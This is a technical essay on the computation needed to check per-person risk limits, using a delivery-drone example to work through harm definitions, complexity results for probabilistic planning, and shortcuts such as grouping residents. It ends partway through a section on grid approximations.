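# The computational cost of checking that no individual's risk of harm exceeds a limit

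## What a limit on each person's risk requires

A per-person limit is a safety rule that permits an action only if, for every person the action could affect, the probability of harm to that person stays at or below a fixed threshold. Regulators apply such limits to people who live near airports and hazardous installations, engineers have built one into planning software for self-driving cars, and people who work on AI safety have discussed similar rules for AI systems in general. Checking the rule can take a great deal of computation, because a system needs a probability for each person and each action it is considering, and it needs them in time to act. Some checks require less computation, but most of them guarantee something somewhat different from what the rule requires, and sometimes to different people.

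Suppose a delivery drone carries parcels over a town of 100,000 people. For each flight, its software has half a second to choose among 50 candidate routes. The limit is that no resident may face more than a one-in-a-million probability of dying because of the flight. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, but the setting is realistic enough. *Third party risk modelling of Unmanned Aircraft System operations* applies measures of individual and societal risk to a hypothetical drone parcel service in the Dutch city of Delft.

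Written as a formula, the rule is:

P(Hᵢ = 1 | s, a, π, M) ≤ p, for every person i in N

Here s is the situation at the moment of choice, a is the action being considered, π is the system's later behavior, and M is the model that supplies the probabilities. Hᵢ equals 1 if person i suffers the harm and 0 if not. N is the set of affected people and p is the threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same expression, with a single H for harm of any kind. The per-person version has one H for each person, so a route for the drone is allowed only if it satisfies all 100,000 inequalities.

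### Who counts, and what counts as harm

Someone has to decide who belongs in N. For drones in the European Union, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) counts deaths among third parties but not among people involved in the operation, who should accept the risk by informed consent. Whether a person is a third party can depend on the type of collision. In *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020) note that airline passengers are not third parties when two airliners collide, but are when a drone hits their plane. They define individual risk as the yearly probability of death for an average unprotected person who lives permanently at a given location. This differs from the risk to a resident who works across town, and it leaves out people who are only passing through, such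 as a cyclist.

In a self-driving car, who is in N depends on the sensors. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that assigns a risk value to every road user for every candidate trajectory, which in practice means every road user the car has detected. If the sensors miss a child behind a parked van, every inequality can hold while the child is in danger.

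The harm event, the outcome whose probability the rule limits, must be defined just as carefully. EASA uses fatal injury, partly because death is well defined and almost never goes unreported. The definition must also include the cause of death, with something like "resident i dies because of this flight". In a town of 100,000, two or three people die on an ordinary day, so if the event were "resident i dies today", every route would fail the check, and so would not flying at all. Deciding whether a death happened because of the flight requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

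A treatment's measured risk of harm depends on what it is compared with, as a medical example in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 20% of patients die. An earlier definition, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, compares each treatment with no treatment, so Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. *Quantifying Harm* also compares the treatments with each other, which raises the figures to 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. A 15% limit would therefore allow both treatments under the first definition and neither under the second.

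### Over what period, in which model, followed by what

A probability of harm is hard to interpret without a time period. For someone at a fixed location, Jiang and colleagues calculate the yearly risk from n flights with risks r₁, r₂, …, r_n as 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_n). A resident whose risk from each flight is exactly the drone's limit therefore has a yearly risk of about one in a thousand if there are 1,000 flights a year. That is a thousand times the maximum of one in a million per year that the Netherlands accepts in populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations.

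The same issue arises within a single maneuver. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues multiplies the probability of a collision by its estimated severity at each moment of a trajectory, then keeps only the highest product, because the values at successive moments are not independent. But the probability of a collision at some point in the trajectory is at least as high as the probability at the worst moment, and can be much higher. A limit on the risk at the worst moment is therefore weaker than the same limit on the risk over the whole trajectory.

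All of these probabilities come from a world model, a description of how actions lead to outcomes. A common form is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. For the drone, a state might record its position, battery charge, the wind and where people are. An action might be flying the next leg of the route. The model then gives the chance that a motor fails on that leg, and where the drone comes down if it does.

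*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) guarantees safety only "within the assumed model", and the same qualification applies to any calculation of this type. If the model puts the lunchtime crowd in the wrong square, even a correct calculation will protect the wrong people. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which model is right. Their system would consider many candidate theories, weigh each by its prior plausibility and its fit with the data, and bound the probability of harm using a theory that is both plausible and cautious.

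The last ingredient, π, is the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions now and later. It matters because the risk of an action usually depends on what the system does next. Heck and colleagues give an example with a limit of 10% on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. The system makes two choices in a row, and each offers a riskier option. Taking both riskier options breaks the limit, so the riskier option at the second step is acceptable only if the system took the safer one at the first. The system therefore can't rely on a fixed list of safe actions.

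The drone could assume that it will fly as safely as possible, that it will fly as dangerously as possible, or that it will follow its actual policy. Heck and colleagues define risk under the first two assumptions as the minimum and maximum probability of reaching a bad state over all policies. With one harm event, the drone can aim for the minimum. With many people, each person's minimum may require a different policy. Suppose the route forks, and one branch passes low over Anna's house while the other passes low over Ben's. Anna's minimum risk is zero because the drone could take Ben's branch, and Ben's is zero because it could take Anna's, but every policy endangers at least one of them. The per-person limit requires a single policy that keeps everyone's risk under p, and checking each person's minimum separately does not show that such a policy exists.

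### How a check can fail

The check must finish within the decision time, which is the interval between receiving the situation and having to act. A sound check never approves an action that breaks the limit, provided the world model is right. A check that rejects every action is sound and instantaneous, but it produces false refusals, which are rejections of actions that respect the limit. False refusals can stop a system from acting. A vehicle that accepts no collision risk cannot drive, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues give this problem as the reason some residual risk is unavoidable.

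Checks that rely on random samples can rarely be sound in this strict sense, because any sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Instead, they have a confidence level, which is the probability that the check does not approve an action that breaks the limit. This differs from the threshold p, which concerns a resident's risk of harm from a flight. A confidence of 99% means that a route that breaks the limit has at most a 1% chance of being approved. Neither number determines how far over the limit such a route may be.

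If no candidate passes, the system needs a fallback action. The drone can stay on the ground before take-off, but it has no equally harmless option in mid-air. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues may exceed its "maximum acceptable risk" when it has no other trajectory. It then selects trajectories on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress, until a valid one is available again. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the threshold a very strong preference rather than a guarantee for passers-by.

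### Per-person, collective and any-harm limits

Two other rules look similar to the per-person limit and behave quite differently. A collective limit bounds the expected number of people harmed, which is the sum of all the individual probabilities. An any-harm limit bounds the probability that at least one person is harmed. Suppose every resident of the drone's town sits exactly at one in a million:

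| Limit | Quantity it bounds | Value in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Per-person | The highest individual probability of harm | One in a million |
| Collective | The expected number of people harmed | 0.1 per flight |
| Any-harm | The probability that someone is harmed | About 9.5% per flight, if harms are independent |

The 9.5% is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This probability depends on how the harms are correlated, while the expected number of deaths does not. If one rare disaster would kill the whole town at once, the probability that someone dies is one in a million. If each accident can kill only one person, the individual probabilities add up to 10%. A falling parcel drone is much closer to the second case.

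Rules of each type already exist. EASA sets a collective target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If flights lasted six minutes and everyone in a town faced the maximum risk allowed by the drone's per-person limit, there would be an average of one death per flight hour, a million times that target. For societal risk, Jiang and colleagues describe curves that give the yearly probability of an accident with n or more deaths, where n = 1 is the any-harm case. Several countries cap these curves at C/n^α, mainly for hazardous installations. The Netherlands uses α = 2, which penalizes large accidents more heavily than Britain's α = 1.

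An any-harm limit becomes very strict when it covers many people. The probability that someone is harmed is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, so one safe way to keep it from exceeding one in a million is to divide that amount equally among the residents. In a town of 100,000, each person's limit is then 10⁻¹¹, and in a town twice the size it is half that. A per-person limit stays the same however many people are exposed, and dividing it by their number is a known mistake in industrial risk assessment.

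If all three rules use the same number, the collective limit is the strictest, because an action that meets it also meets the any-harm limit, and an action that meets the any-harm limit also meets the per-person limit. In practice the numbers differ, and a collective limit may then protect an individual very little. For example, a limit of one expected death per million flight hours would allow 1,000 hours of flying a year even if nearly all the risk fell on one household. One person in that household could then face about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed each year.

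### Why limit each person's risk

A population's average risk can be low even when one person's risk is high. Beckers and colleagues use a framework from Heidari and others that represents a policy as a list of probabilities of harm (p₁, …, pₙ), one for each member of the population. A policy that is certain to harm the first person and nobody else has the same average risk as a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of harm, but most of us do not regard the two as equivalent.

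The drone can face the same choice. Route A gives each resident a risk of one in two million, for a total of 0.05 expected deaths. Route B passes low over one house, where the occupant has a 1% chance of dying, and endangers nobody else. Route B has fewer expected deaths, 0.01, and an average risk of one in ten million. A planner that minimizes expected deaths picks Route B, even though the occupant's risk is 10,000 times the per-person limit.

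Geisslinger and colleagues warn that minimizing overall risk can leave some individuals with exceptionally high risks, so they add terms for equality and for the worst-off to the planner's cost function. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, they compared this planner with a "selfish" one that minimizes only the car's own risk. Their planner's 100 highest risk values for each group were much lower for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner's, and similar for the car itself. This is decent evidence that the choice of objective changes who bears the risk. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, since they leave the maximum acceptable risk for society to settle. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes the related criticism that recent motion planners calculate risk from the automated vehicle's point of view, or assume that it is the same for everyone involved,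 which does not guarantee that they reduce each road user's risk.

The per-person limit ignores how many people are exposed. It rejects a route that exposes one resident to a risk of two in a million and nobody else to any risk, but accepts a route that exposes all 100,000 residents to a risk of one in a million, with 50,000 times the expected deaths. Whether that can ever be right is a moral question about what each person is owed. Many regulators avoid answering it by limiting both each person's risk and the total risk, as the United States does for rocket launches. In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, has separate criteria for individual and societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on risk thresholds for AI, traces the distinction to the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, who observed that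 the two ways of valuing risk often conflict.

### Proposals for AI systems

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that would run alongside an AI system and reject an action if its probability of causing harm might be too high. It needs a world model, a specification of harm and a verifier that compares the estimated risk with a threshold. Their harm event is a single yes-or-no variable. If harm means "somebody gets hurt", the guardrail limits the probability that anyone is hurt. Limiting each person's risk would require a separate variable and bound for each person.

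An online discussion about programming AI systems to follow the law came closer to the per-person rule. It began with suggestions to permit only actions with a probability below 0.0001 of breaking any law, or only actions for which the expected number of broken laws is below 0.001. These correspond to an any-harm limit and a collective limit, with broken laws in place of harmed people. The thresholds were above zero so that the system could still act, since the surest way to avoid breaking laws is to do nothing. One participant, Michael St Jules, then tried to state the prohibition on killing numerically. Under this version, an action would be forbidden if it gave any particular person a probability greater than p of dying at least a set time earlier than if the system did nothing.

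Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher, objected that the system's input might be a camera image, and nobody knows how to define "person" in terms of pixels. He also objected that it is unclear what inaction would be for a self-driving car, and that if small actions have large, unpredictable effects on who lives and who dies, a rule against causing deaths would forbid everything. St Jules replied to the last point that the rule applies to one person at a time. Almost anything the system does may change somebody's date of death, but the probability that it makes a given person die sooner is extremely small. Shah withdrew that objection. St Jules also conceded that the rule would allow a lottery in which each person's chance of being killed stayed under p, and suggested adding separate limits for a randomly chosen person or for average life expectancy.

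Shah's remaining objection to the literal rule, made as an aside, was that implementing "don't kill a person" in code would require looping over all people and making a prediction for each, which would take an enormous amount of computation. He gave no figures, and his main argument was that a system able to interpret laws well could simply follow instructions. In the drone's town, the loop has 100,000 steps for each route and five million for all 50. Finishing in half a second would allow a tenth of a microsecond to compute each probability.

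## Why an exact check can take too long

If the software checks every resident and every route separately, the time it needs is a product of three factors:

number of people × number of candidate actions × time to compute one probability

At one millisecond per probability, checking 50 routes for 100,000 residents takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, but the drone has half a second. The software can save time by rejecting a route as soon as it finds one resident whose risk exceeds the limit. If any acceptable route will do, it can also stop at the first one that passes. But to approve even one route, it must check every resident, which takes 100 seconds.

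More hardware deals with the first two factors fairly well. The five million calculations are independent, so 10,000 processors that shared them perfectly would finish in half a second, and a town twice the size would need twice as many processors to finish in the same time. The time to calculate one probability, assumed here to be a millisecond, can grow much faster, because in the worst case each extra uncertain fact can double it.

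### The cost of a single probability

A lot depends on how the world model is written down. The simplest way is to list every state and, for each action, the probability of moving from any state to any other. Once a policy fixes the actions, the probability that one resident, Anna, comes to harm follows from a short recursion:

h₀(s) = 1 if Anna has already come to harm in state s, and 0 if not

hₖ₊₁(s) = the sum, over all next states s′, of t(s, s′) × hₖ(s′)

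Here t(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and hₖ(s) is the probability that Anna comes to harm within k steps, starting from s. The model treats harm as permanent. Each round takes at most one multiplication per pair of states, so 1,000 states and 100 steps require at most 100 million multiplications.

Most realistic worlds have too many states to list. If a state records 40 yes-or-no facts about motors, gusts, battery cells and crowded squares, there are 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. A compact description avoids the list by giving, for each fact, the probability that it becomes true, depending on the action and on other facts. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) illustrates this with a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds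 with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" therefore works with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. Evaluating a plan means deciding whether its probability of success exceeds a threshold. This is easy for the sand castle, which has two facts and four states, but with 40 facts the same calculation might have to go through a trillion states.

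A cleverer method might avoid most of them. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work grows with the length of the input, gives good reason to doubt that any method does so in every world. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer.

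Each problem in the class PP can be described using a fast program that flips coins as it runs and ends with a yes or a no. The problem is to decide whether more than half of all the possible sequences of coin flips end in yes. Running the program on one sequence is easy, but there may be trillions of sequences, and the number ending in yes may be very close to half. The standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether most assignments of true and false to the variables of a logical formula make the formula true.

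Goldsmith and colleagues prove that evaluating a plan in a compactly described world is as hard as MAJSAT, by turning any formula into a world. Take three facts about the drone: A, the battery fails; B, the motor fails; C, the parachute fails. Suppose the drone hits Anna exactly when this formula is true:

(A or B) and (A or C)

The drone hits Anna if the battery fails, or if the motor and the parachute both fail. Each fact has a probability of 1/2, which is unrealistically high for a drone but keeps the counting simple. In the first step, the world moves to one of eight states, one for each combination of A, B and C, with a probability of 1/8 each. In the second step, it moves to a state in which Anna is hurt if the formula is true, or safe if it is false. The formula is true in the four combinations in which the battery fails, and in the one in which the battery works but the motor and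 the parachute both fail, so Anna's risk is 5/8.

Deciding whether her risk exceeds 1/2 is therefore the same as deciding whether most combinations make the formula true. This works for formulas of any length, and the description of the world grows only about as fast as the formula, even though the number of combinations doubles with every variable. So anyone with a fast and exact way of evaluating plans could also quickly solve MAJSAT and every other problem in PP. Plan evaluation is itself in PP, because one can draw all possible runs of a plan as equally likely branches of a tree and ask whether enough of them end in harm. Plan evaluation is thus PP-complete, meaning that it belongs to PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

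The check is just as hard when the threshold is far below 1/2. If an initial step leads to the eight states with a probability of two in a million, and otherwise to a safe landing, Anna's risk becomes 5/8 of two in a million, or 1.25 in a million. Her risk exceeds the drone's limit exactly when most combinations make the formula true. With 60 variables instead of three, a computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years to check one resident's risk from one route.

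Finding a good plan is harder still. Suppose the drone determines A by choosing between a battery that is sure to fail and one that is sure to hold. Anna's risk is 1 with the bad battery and 1/4 with the good one. Comparing them took two counts. If the drone had 30 such choices, there would be about a billion plans, each requiring its own count over the variables left to chance. Goldsmith and colleagues show that finding a good plan of limited size is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then solving a PP problem to check it.

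In a longer paper, *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk set these results beside those for worlds whose states are listed one by one:

| Task | Listed states | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a given plan without loops | Polynomial time | PP-complete |
| Evaluate a given plan with loops | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
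| Find a good plan of limited size, without loops | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Find a good policy of any size | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Plans with loops raise the complexity to PSPACE because an instruction such as "circle until the wind drops" has no fixed last step. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and the hardest of these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In a listed world, a short plan is harder to find than a policy of any size because it has to use the same action in many different states and still work.

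In the middle column, "polynomial time" means polynomial in the number of states. The drone with 40 facts has 1.1 trillion states, so a check that needs them all listed can take too long even if it runs in polynomial time.

### One policy, or any policy

These evaluation results apply to a policy that is already fixed. Checking that it respects the limit for N people takes N calculations, one per person, or sometimes fewer. For example, if a crash ends the flight, the software can calculate once where the drone is likely to come down and use the result to find everyone's risk.

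Often, though, the system's later actions are not yet fixed. It must then check whether an action leaves at least one way of continuing that keeps everyone's risk under the limit. A shield, a component that blocks actions before they happen, must make the same check. This can't be done with a separate calculation for each person, as we saw in the example of the fork between Anna's house and Ben's.

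*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for a general version of the problem, in which a controller must meet several requirements at once, each with its own probability. In the paper's introductory example, one action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second, another reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never the first, and a third reaches both with probability 0.5. No action is best for both targets, so the question is which pairs of probabilities the controller can achieve. The algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Etessami and colleagues mostly leave aside how the time grows with the number of requirements, because the model is typically far larger than the list of requirements.

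Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of requirements. They consider this practical because most applications have a large model and few requirements. Under a per-person limit, however, the drone has one requirement for each of the 100,000 residents, so the exponent is 100,000.

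For "reach" goals, in which the system must visit certain states, Randour and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The proof converts a logic game into an MDP. The controller and a fair coin alternately set the variables of a formula, one at a time. Each clause becomes a target, which the run visits whenever one of these values makes the clause true. The controller can be certain of visiting every target only if it can respond to every possible sequence of coin flips in a way that makes all the clauses true. Deciding whether it can do so is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

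A second construction of theirs shows how much memory such a controller may need. The world makes k random turns, left or right, and then the controller must make k turns, each the opposite of the corresponding random one. This takes only 2k targets, but the controller needs 2ᵏ memory states to get every turn right. For 100 targets, that is about 10¹⁵ states.

A per-person limit is a "stay safe" goal, since it requires the system to avoid the states in which Anna comes to harm with probability at least 1 − p. The exponential-time algorithm covers such goals, but the PSPACE-hardness proof is for "reach" goals and doesn't carry over in any obvious way. Randour and colleagues leave the exact complexity in the number of requirements open. Their hardness proof uses targets that the controller must visit with certainty. The corresponding "stay safe" problem is easy because, if nobody may face any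 risk, the system has a single goal of avoiding every state in which anyone comes to harm. Any difficulty must therefore come from risk limits above zero.

The question still appears to be open. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, repeat the PSPACE result for "reach" goals, attribute it to the need to remember which targets the run has already visited, and restrict their own work to targets that the system can never leave. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) has a hardness result for safety, but it concerns several possible worlds rather than many people in one world. A single policy must avoid harm with certainty in each world, with no information at the start about which one it is in. Deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-hard, and the bound on the algorithm's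 running time includes a factor that doubles with each additional world. This matters for a guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, which considers many candidate theories. If the system had to find one policy that was safe under 20 of them, that factor would be about a million.

### Keeping a record of who has come to harm

The exponential algorithm has to keep a record of who has already been harmed. Suppose the harm event is being injured at least once, and the drone can drop a part on somebody and fly on. Once it has injured Anna, another pass over her house cannot add to her probability of being injured at least once. A policy that remembers this can direct the remaining risk to her and spare Ben, whose probability of injury could still exceed his limit. This is perverse treatment of Anna, but the rule as written permits it, so an exact calculation has to take it into account.

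So the software replaces each state s with a pair (s, v), where v is a list of N zeros and ones showing who has already been harmed. Winkler and Weininger (2021), in *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*, call this construction goal-unfolding and describe it as folklore. For Anna and Ben there are four possible lists: neither harmed, only Anna, only Ben, and both. For ten people there are 1,024, and for N people there are 2ᴺ. For the drone's town, that number has 30,103 digits.

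Most of these records could never occur on a single flight. But even if a flight could injure at most two people, a town of 100,000 would have about five billion possible records, and each might have to be combined with every state of the drone. Limiting the expected number of times each person is harmed is a substitute that needs less computation, because it requires no record. The 2ᴺ argument applies to one particular method and doesn't prove that every exact method needs that many states, so the complexity of "stay safe" goals can still be an open question.

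The record is unnecessary if harm always ends the run. For example, if a parcel drone can hurt people only by crashing, the crash site shows who was hit. Assuming every flight ends, keeping Anna's risk at or below p means that the probability of ending in a state where she is unharmed must be at least 1 − p. The final states are absorbing, meaning that the system never leaves them, and for absorbing targets Etessami and colleagues reduce the problem to a linear program of polynomial size. The resulting policy needs no memory of earlier events. Harm does not always end the run for a drone that sheds parts in flight, or for a fleet that flies all day under one policy.

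A polynomial-time algorithm may still take too long. If an algorithm takes n² steps and n is 100,000, it takes ten billion steps, which is more than the drone can complete in half a second.

Nested limits are also manageable. Suppose Anna has one limit for any injury, a stricter one for serious injury and an even stricter one for death. Every death is also a serious injury, and every serious injury is an injury, so the software only has to record the worst harm she has suffered so far. Randour and colleagues handle q nested requirements with q + 1 copies of the model, one for each level, instead of 2^q. This saves computation when one person has several nested limits, but not when many people have one limit each, since injuring Anna does not imply injuring Ben.

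The policy may also have to be random. Randour and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, each of which satisfies only one of two requirements. If each requirement must hold with probability at least 1/2, the controller has to flip a fair coin. A coin flip can also be necessary at the fork. Suppose each branch gives the person below it, Anna or Ben, a risk of 1.6 in a million and the other person none. Always taking the same branch breaks the limit for the person below it. Flipping a fair coin gives each of them a risk of 0.8 in a million, which is within both limits. But if the software repeats the check after the coin has landed, one person faces a risk of 1.6 in a million and the route fails. Whether a lottery between Anna and Ben is acceptable depends on when the check happens, so a software designer has to decide the timing explicitly.

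### Deciding what counts as harm

In all of these calculations, the model already labels certain states as harm. If the rule covers only harm that the flight causes, the software has to work out the label, which can be hard in itself. Beckers and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a different action, while holding some other facts fixed at their actual values. Holding facts fixed is useful when there is a backup cause. If the drone knocks a cyclist down a second before a falling branch would have done so, the cyclist would have been hurt anyway, but most of us would still say that the drone hurt him. But there are many sets of facts one might hold fixed, about a million if there are 20 facts.

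Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete. A DP problem combines two tasks: finding something, as in NP, and showing that something else does not exist. Here, the software has to find a comparison in which the person would have done better, and show that no smaller part of the action would already count as the cause. Computing the amount of harm is harder still, though a binary search over the possible amounts keeps the number of extra NP problems small. Both results apply to a single outcome in which every fact is known. To compute a probability of harm, the software has to decide for each possible outcome whether the action caused harm, so in the worst case it repeats this work for every combination, in addition to the counting in MAJSAT.

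They don't expect this to be a major obstacle in practice. Many cases involve few variables, large policy decisions often have symmetries that reduce the computation, and the simple "but for" test, which holds nothing fixed, is often enough. This reply is convincing for a falling drone, because Anna would almost certainly have been fine if the drone had stayed on the ground, and the software can establish that with at most one extra simulation per outcome. It is less convincing when several systems and people act at once and any one of them alone would have caused the injury.

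Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, is more pessimistic. In his formalization, even a simplified version of checking whether a system has a consistent interpretation of its own rules is NP-complete, and he concludes that any system that makes such judgments quickly must be relying on heuristics. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because a small or well-structured set of rules may allow a check that is both quick and complete. He also argues that no written specification can capture everything in a concept like "harm". His argument uses a mathematical inequality that depends on assuming the concept always retains some ambiguity the specification can't resolve, which is most of what he wants to show. Even without the inequality, there is a practical concern that an exact calculation is exact only for the harm event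 as someone has specified it.

### Hard problems and ordinary cases

Similar difficulties arise in other ethical problems. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) surveys problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds that most are intractable, especially if the system must find the best answer rather than a good one. He uses a salad bar as an introductory example. Judging each ingredient separately takes one step per ingredient. But some good ingredients taste awful together, so finding the best combination of n ingredients by trying them all takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 30 ingredients, at one salad per second, that takes 34 years.

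Checking a fixed policy against the per-person limit takes one more calculation for each resident, so the time needed grows in proportion to the population. Finding a policy that keeps everyone within the limit can take much longer. A choice that lowers one resident's risk may raise another's, so choices may have to be checked in combination, and the number of combinations can grow much faster than the population.

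Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this if "perfect" means finding the best answer to every possible problem within a reasonable time, and if P and NP differ, as is usually assumed. They are much weaker evidence about whether a machine could be right in all the situations it actually meets. A problem is intractable if no fast method works for every input, and the inputs on which fast methods fail may be nothing like a delivery flight. Littman and colleagues raise this possibility. They mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, so heuristics developed for NP might also work for PP. They also note that every class in their comparison below EXP might turn out to equal P, although few researchers expected it.

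This reply holds for a simple model of the drone. In the model, a route has 100 legs, any failure ends the flight, and the software has stored, for each leg and each resident, the chance that a drone failing there would kill that resident. To find a resident's risk from a route, the software multiplies the probability of failure on each leg by the stored chance and adds the results, which takes 100 multiplications. Doing this for all 50 routes and 100,000 residents takes 500 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in about half a second. The model contains nothing like a difficult logical formula, because each leg adds its own share of the risk regardless of the others.

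The time an exact check takes depends less on the number of uncertain facts than on how much they interact. A gust may affect several legs, cold may weaken the battery and slow the parachute, and people may leave a square when it starts to rain. If there are ten yes-or-no conditions and each affects the whole flight, the simplest exact method repeats the sum for all 1,024 combinations, and the time rises from half a second to more than eight minutes. If each condition affects only a leg or two, the software can handle them separately and avoid most of the repetition.

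A very low limit makes it harder to justify shortcuts such as ignoring combinations of events that almost never occur. If a combination has a probability of one in 100,000 and is certain to kill Anna, it puts her risk at ten times the drone's limit of one in a million. A method that is accurate about ordinary flights can therefore be wrong about the events the limit is meant to control.

The reply works for systems with simple physics, few interactions and a harm event that is easy to recognize. It is weaker for a system that has to predict how large numbers of people will respond to it and to one another, because then almost everything may depend on almost everything else.

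Even if the exact check usually finishes, the software needs a rule for when it doesn't. Treating an unfinished check as a failed one keeps the check sound but produces false refusals in the hard cases. These cases will tend to occur when a lot is happening at once, such as during a storm or a street festival. The risk to people living under the route then depends on the fallback action.

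## Checking fewer people

The number of people is usually the easiest to reduce of the three factors that determine how much computation an exact check takes. Most of the 100,000 residents in the drone example live far from any given route, and many of the rest are in almost the same position as their neighbors. The software can often skip most of them and still establish that nobody's risk exceeds one in a million. Each way of skipping people depends on a condition, and when that condition fails, particular people lose their protection, probably without knowing it.

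### People out of reach

Suppose a drone that fails in flight can drift at most 300 meters from its route before it lands. A route of 8 kilometers then endangers a strip of about 5 square kilometers. If the town has 100,000 people spread evenly over 100 square kilometers, about 5,000 of them live in the strip. The other 95,000 have a risk of zero, so the software can leave them out. At one millisecond per probability, checking the route takes 5 seconds instead of 100.

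The strip must include everyone the drone could hit, which may be many more people than it is likely to hit. Allowing for 300 meters of drift might be enough after a motor failure, but not if the drone loses its navigation and flies on until its battery is empty. The software can handle such cases with one extra calculation, the chance that the drone leaves the strip. If that chance is at most one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, nobody outside the strip can have a higher risk than that. A drone that leaves could also come back and hit someone inside the strip, so the software lowers the threshold for all other accidents to 0.9 in a million for the 5,000 people there.

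### The most exposed person

If the resident with the highest risk is within the limit, so is every other resident. The software can therefore check only that resident, provided it can find them without first calculating everyone's risk.

Sometimes analysts can check one hypothetical person instead of a whole group. If that person is at least as exposed as every real one and their risk is within the limit, so is everyone else's. When debris comes through a roof, for example, the people on the top floor are usually in the most danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, and its guide to calculating the risk from falling debris, *High Fidelity Flight Safety Analysis* (2024), allows analysts to treat everyone in a building as if they were on the top floor, even if nobody is actually there. The FAA warns that this shortcut may overstate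 the risk enough to exceed a threshold, so it leads to more false refusals.

When there are several hazards, there may be no single person who is most exposed to all of them. A roof protects people from small fragments, but in an explosion the windows below it can injure them. The FAA lets analysts ignore blast pressures below 2 pounds per square inch for people outdoors, but only below 0.25 for people near windows. Between those pressures, the blast endangers a person near a window but not a person outdoors, who is more exposed to falling debris. The analysis then needs at least two hypothetical people.

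The person at highest risk can also change with the route. At the fork in the earlier example, that person is Anna on one branch and Ben on the other, so the software has to choose a policy before it looks for the person at highest risk.

### Groups and grids

If two residents live in the same type of building, spend the same hours outdoors in the same places and are equally easy to injure, the model gives them the same risk, and the software only needs to calculate it once. If the 5,000 people in the strip fall into 200 such groups, checking a route takes 0.2 seconds. The drone could then check two of the 50 routes within its half second.

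The FAA's guide similarly sorts building roofs into four classes (light metal, wood, composite and reinforced concrete), so analysts rarely have to model an individual building. If a building doesn't fit any class, they analyze it separately.

Grouping preserves the per-person limit only if everyone in a group has the same risk. The FAA's formula for individual risk takes the expected number of casualties among people in a population center who have one type of shelter, and divides it by the number of those people. The result is an average, and analysts compare the largest of these averages with the limit. Suppose a village of 200 people has 0.00005 expected casualties. The average risk is 0.25 in a million, which is within a limit of one in a million. But if all the risk falls on ten people at one end of the village, each of them has a risk of five in a million. An average can't be higher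 than the highest value in the group, so any error it introduces understates the risk to the most exposed person.

Location varies continuously, so no two people are in exactly the same place. Here the software can use a grid. It calculates the risk to a hypothetical person at each grid point and adds a margin for everyone in between:

risk at any location ≤ risk at the nearest grid point + L × distance to that point

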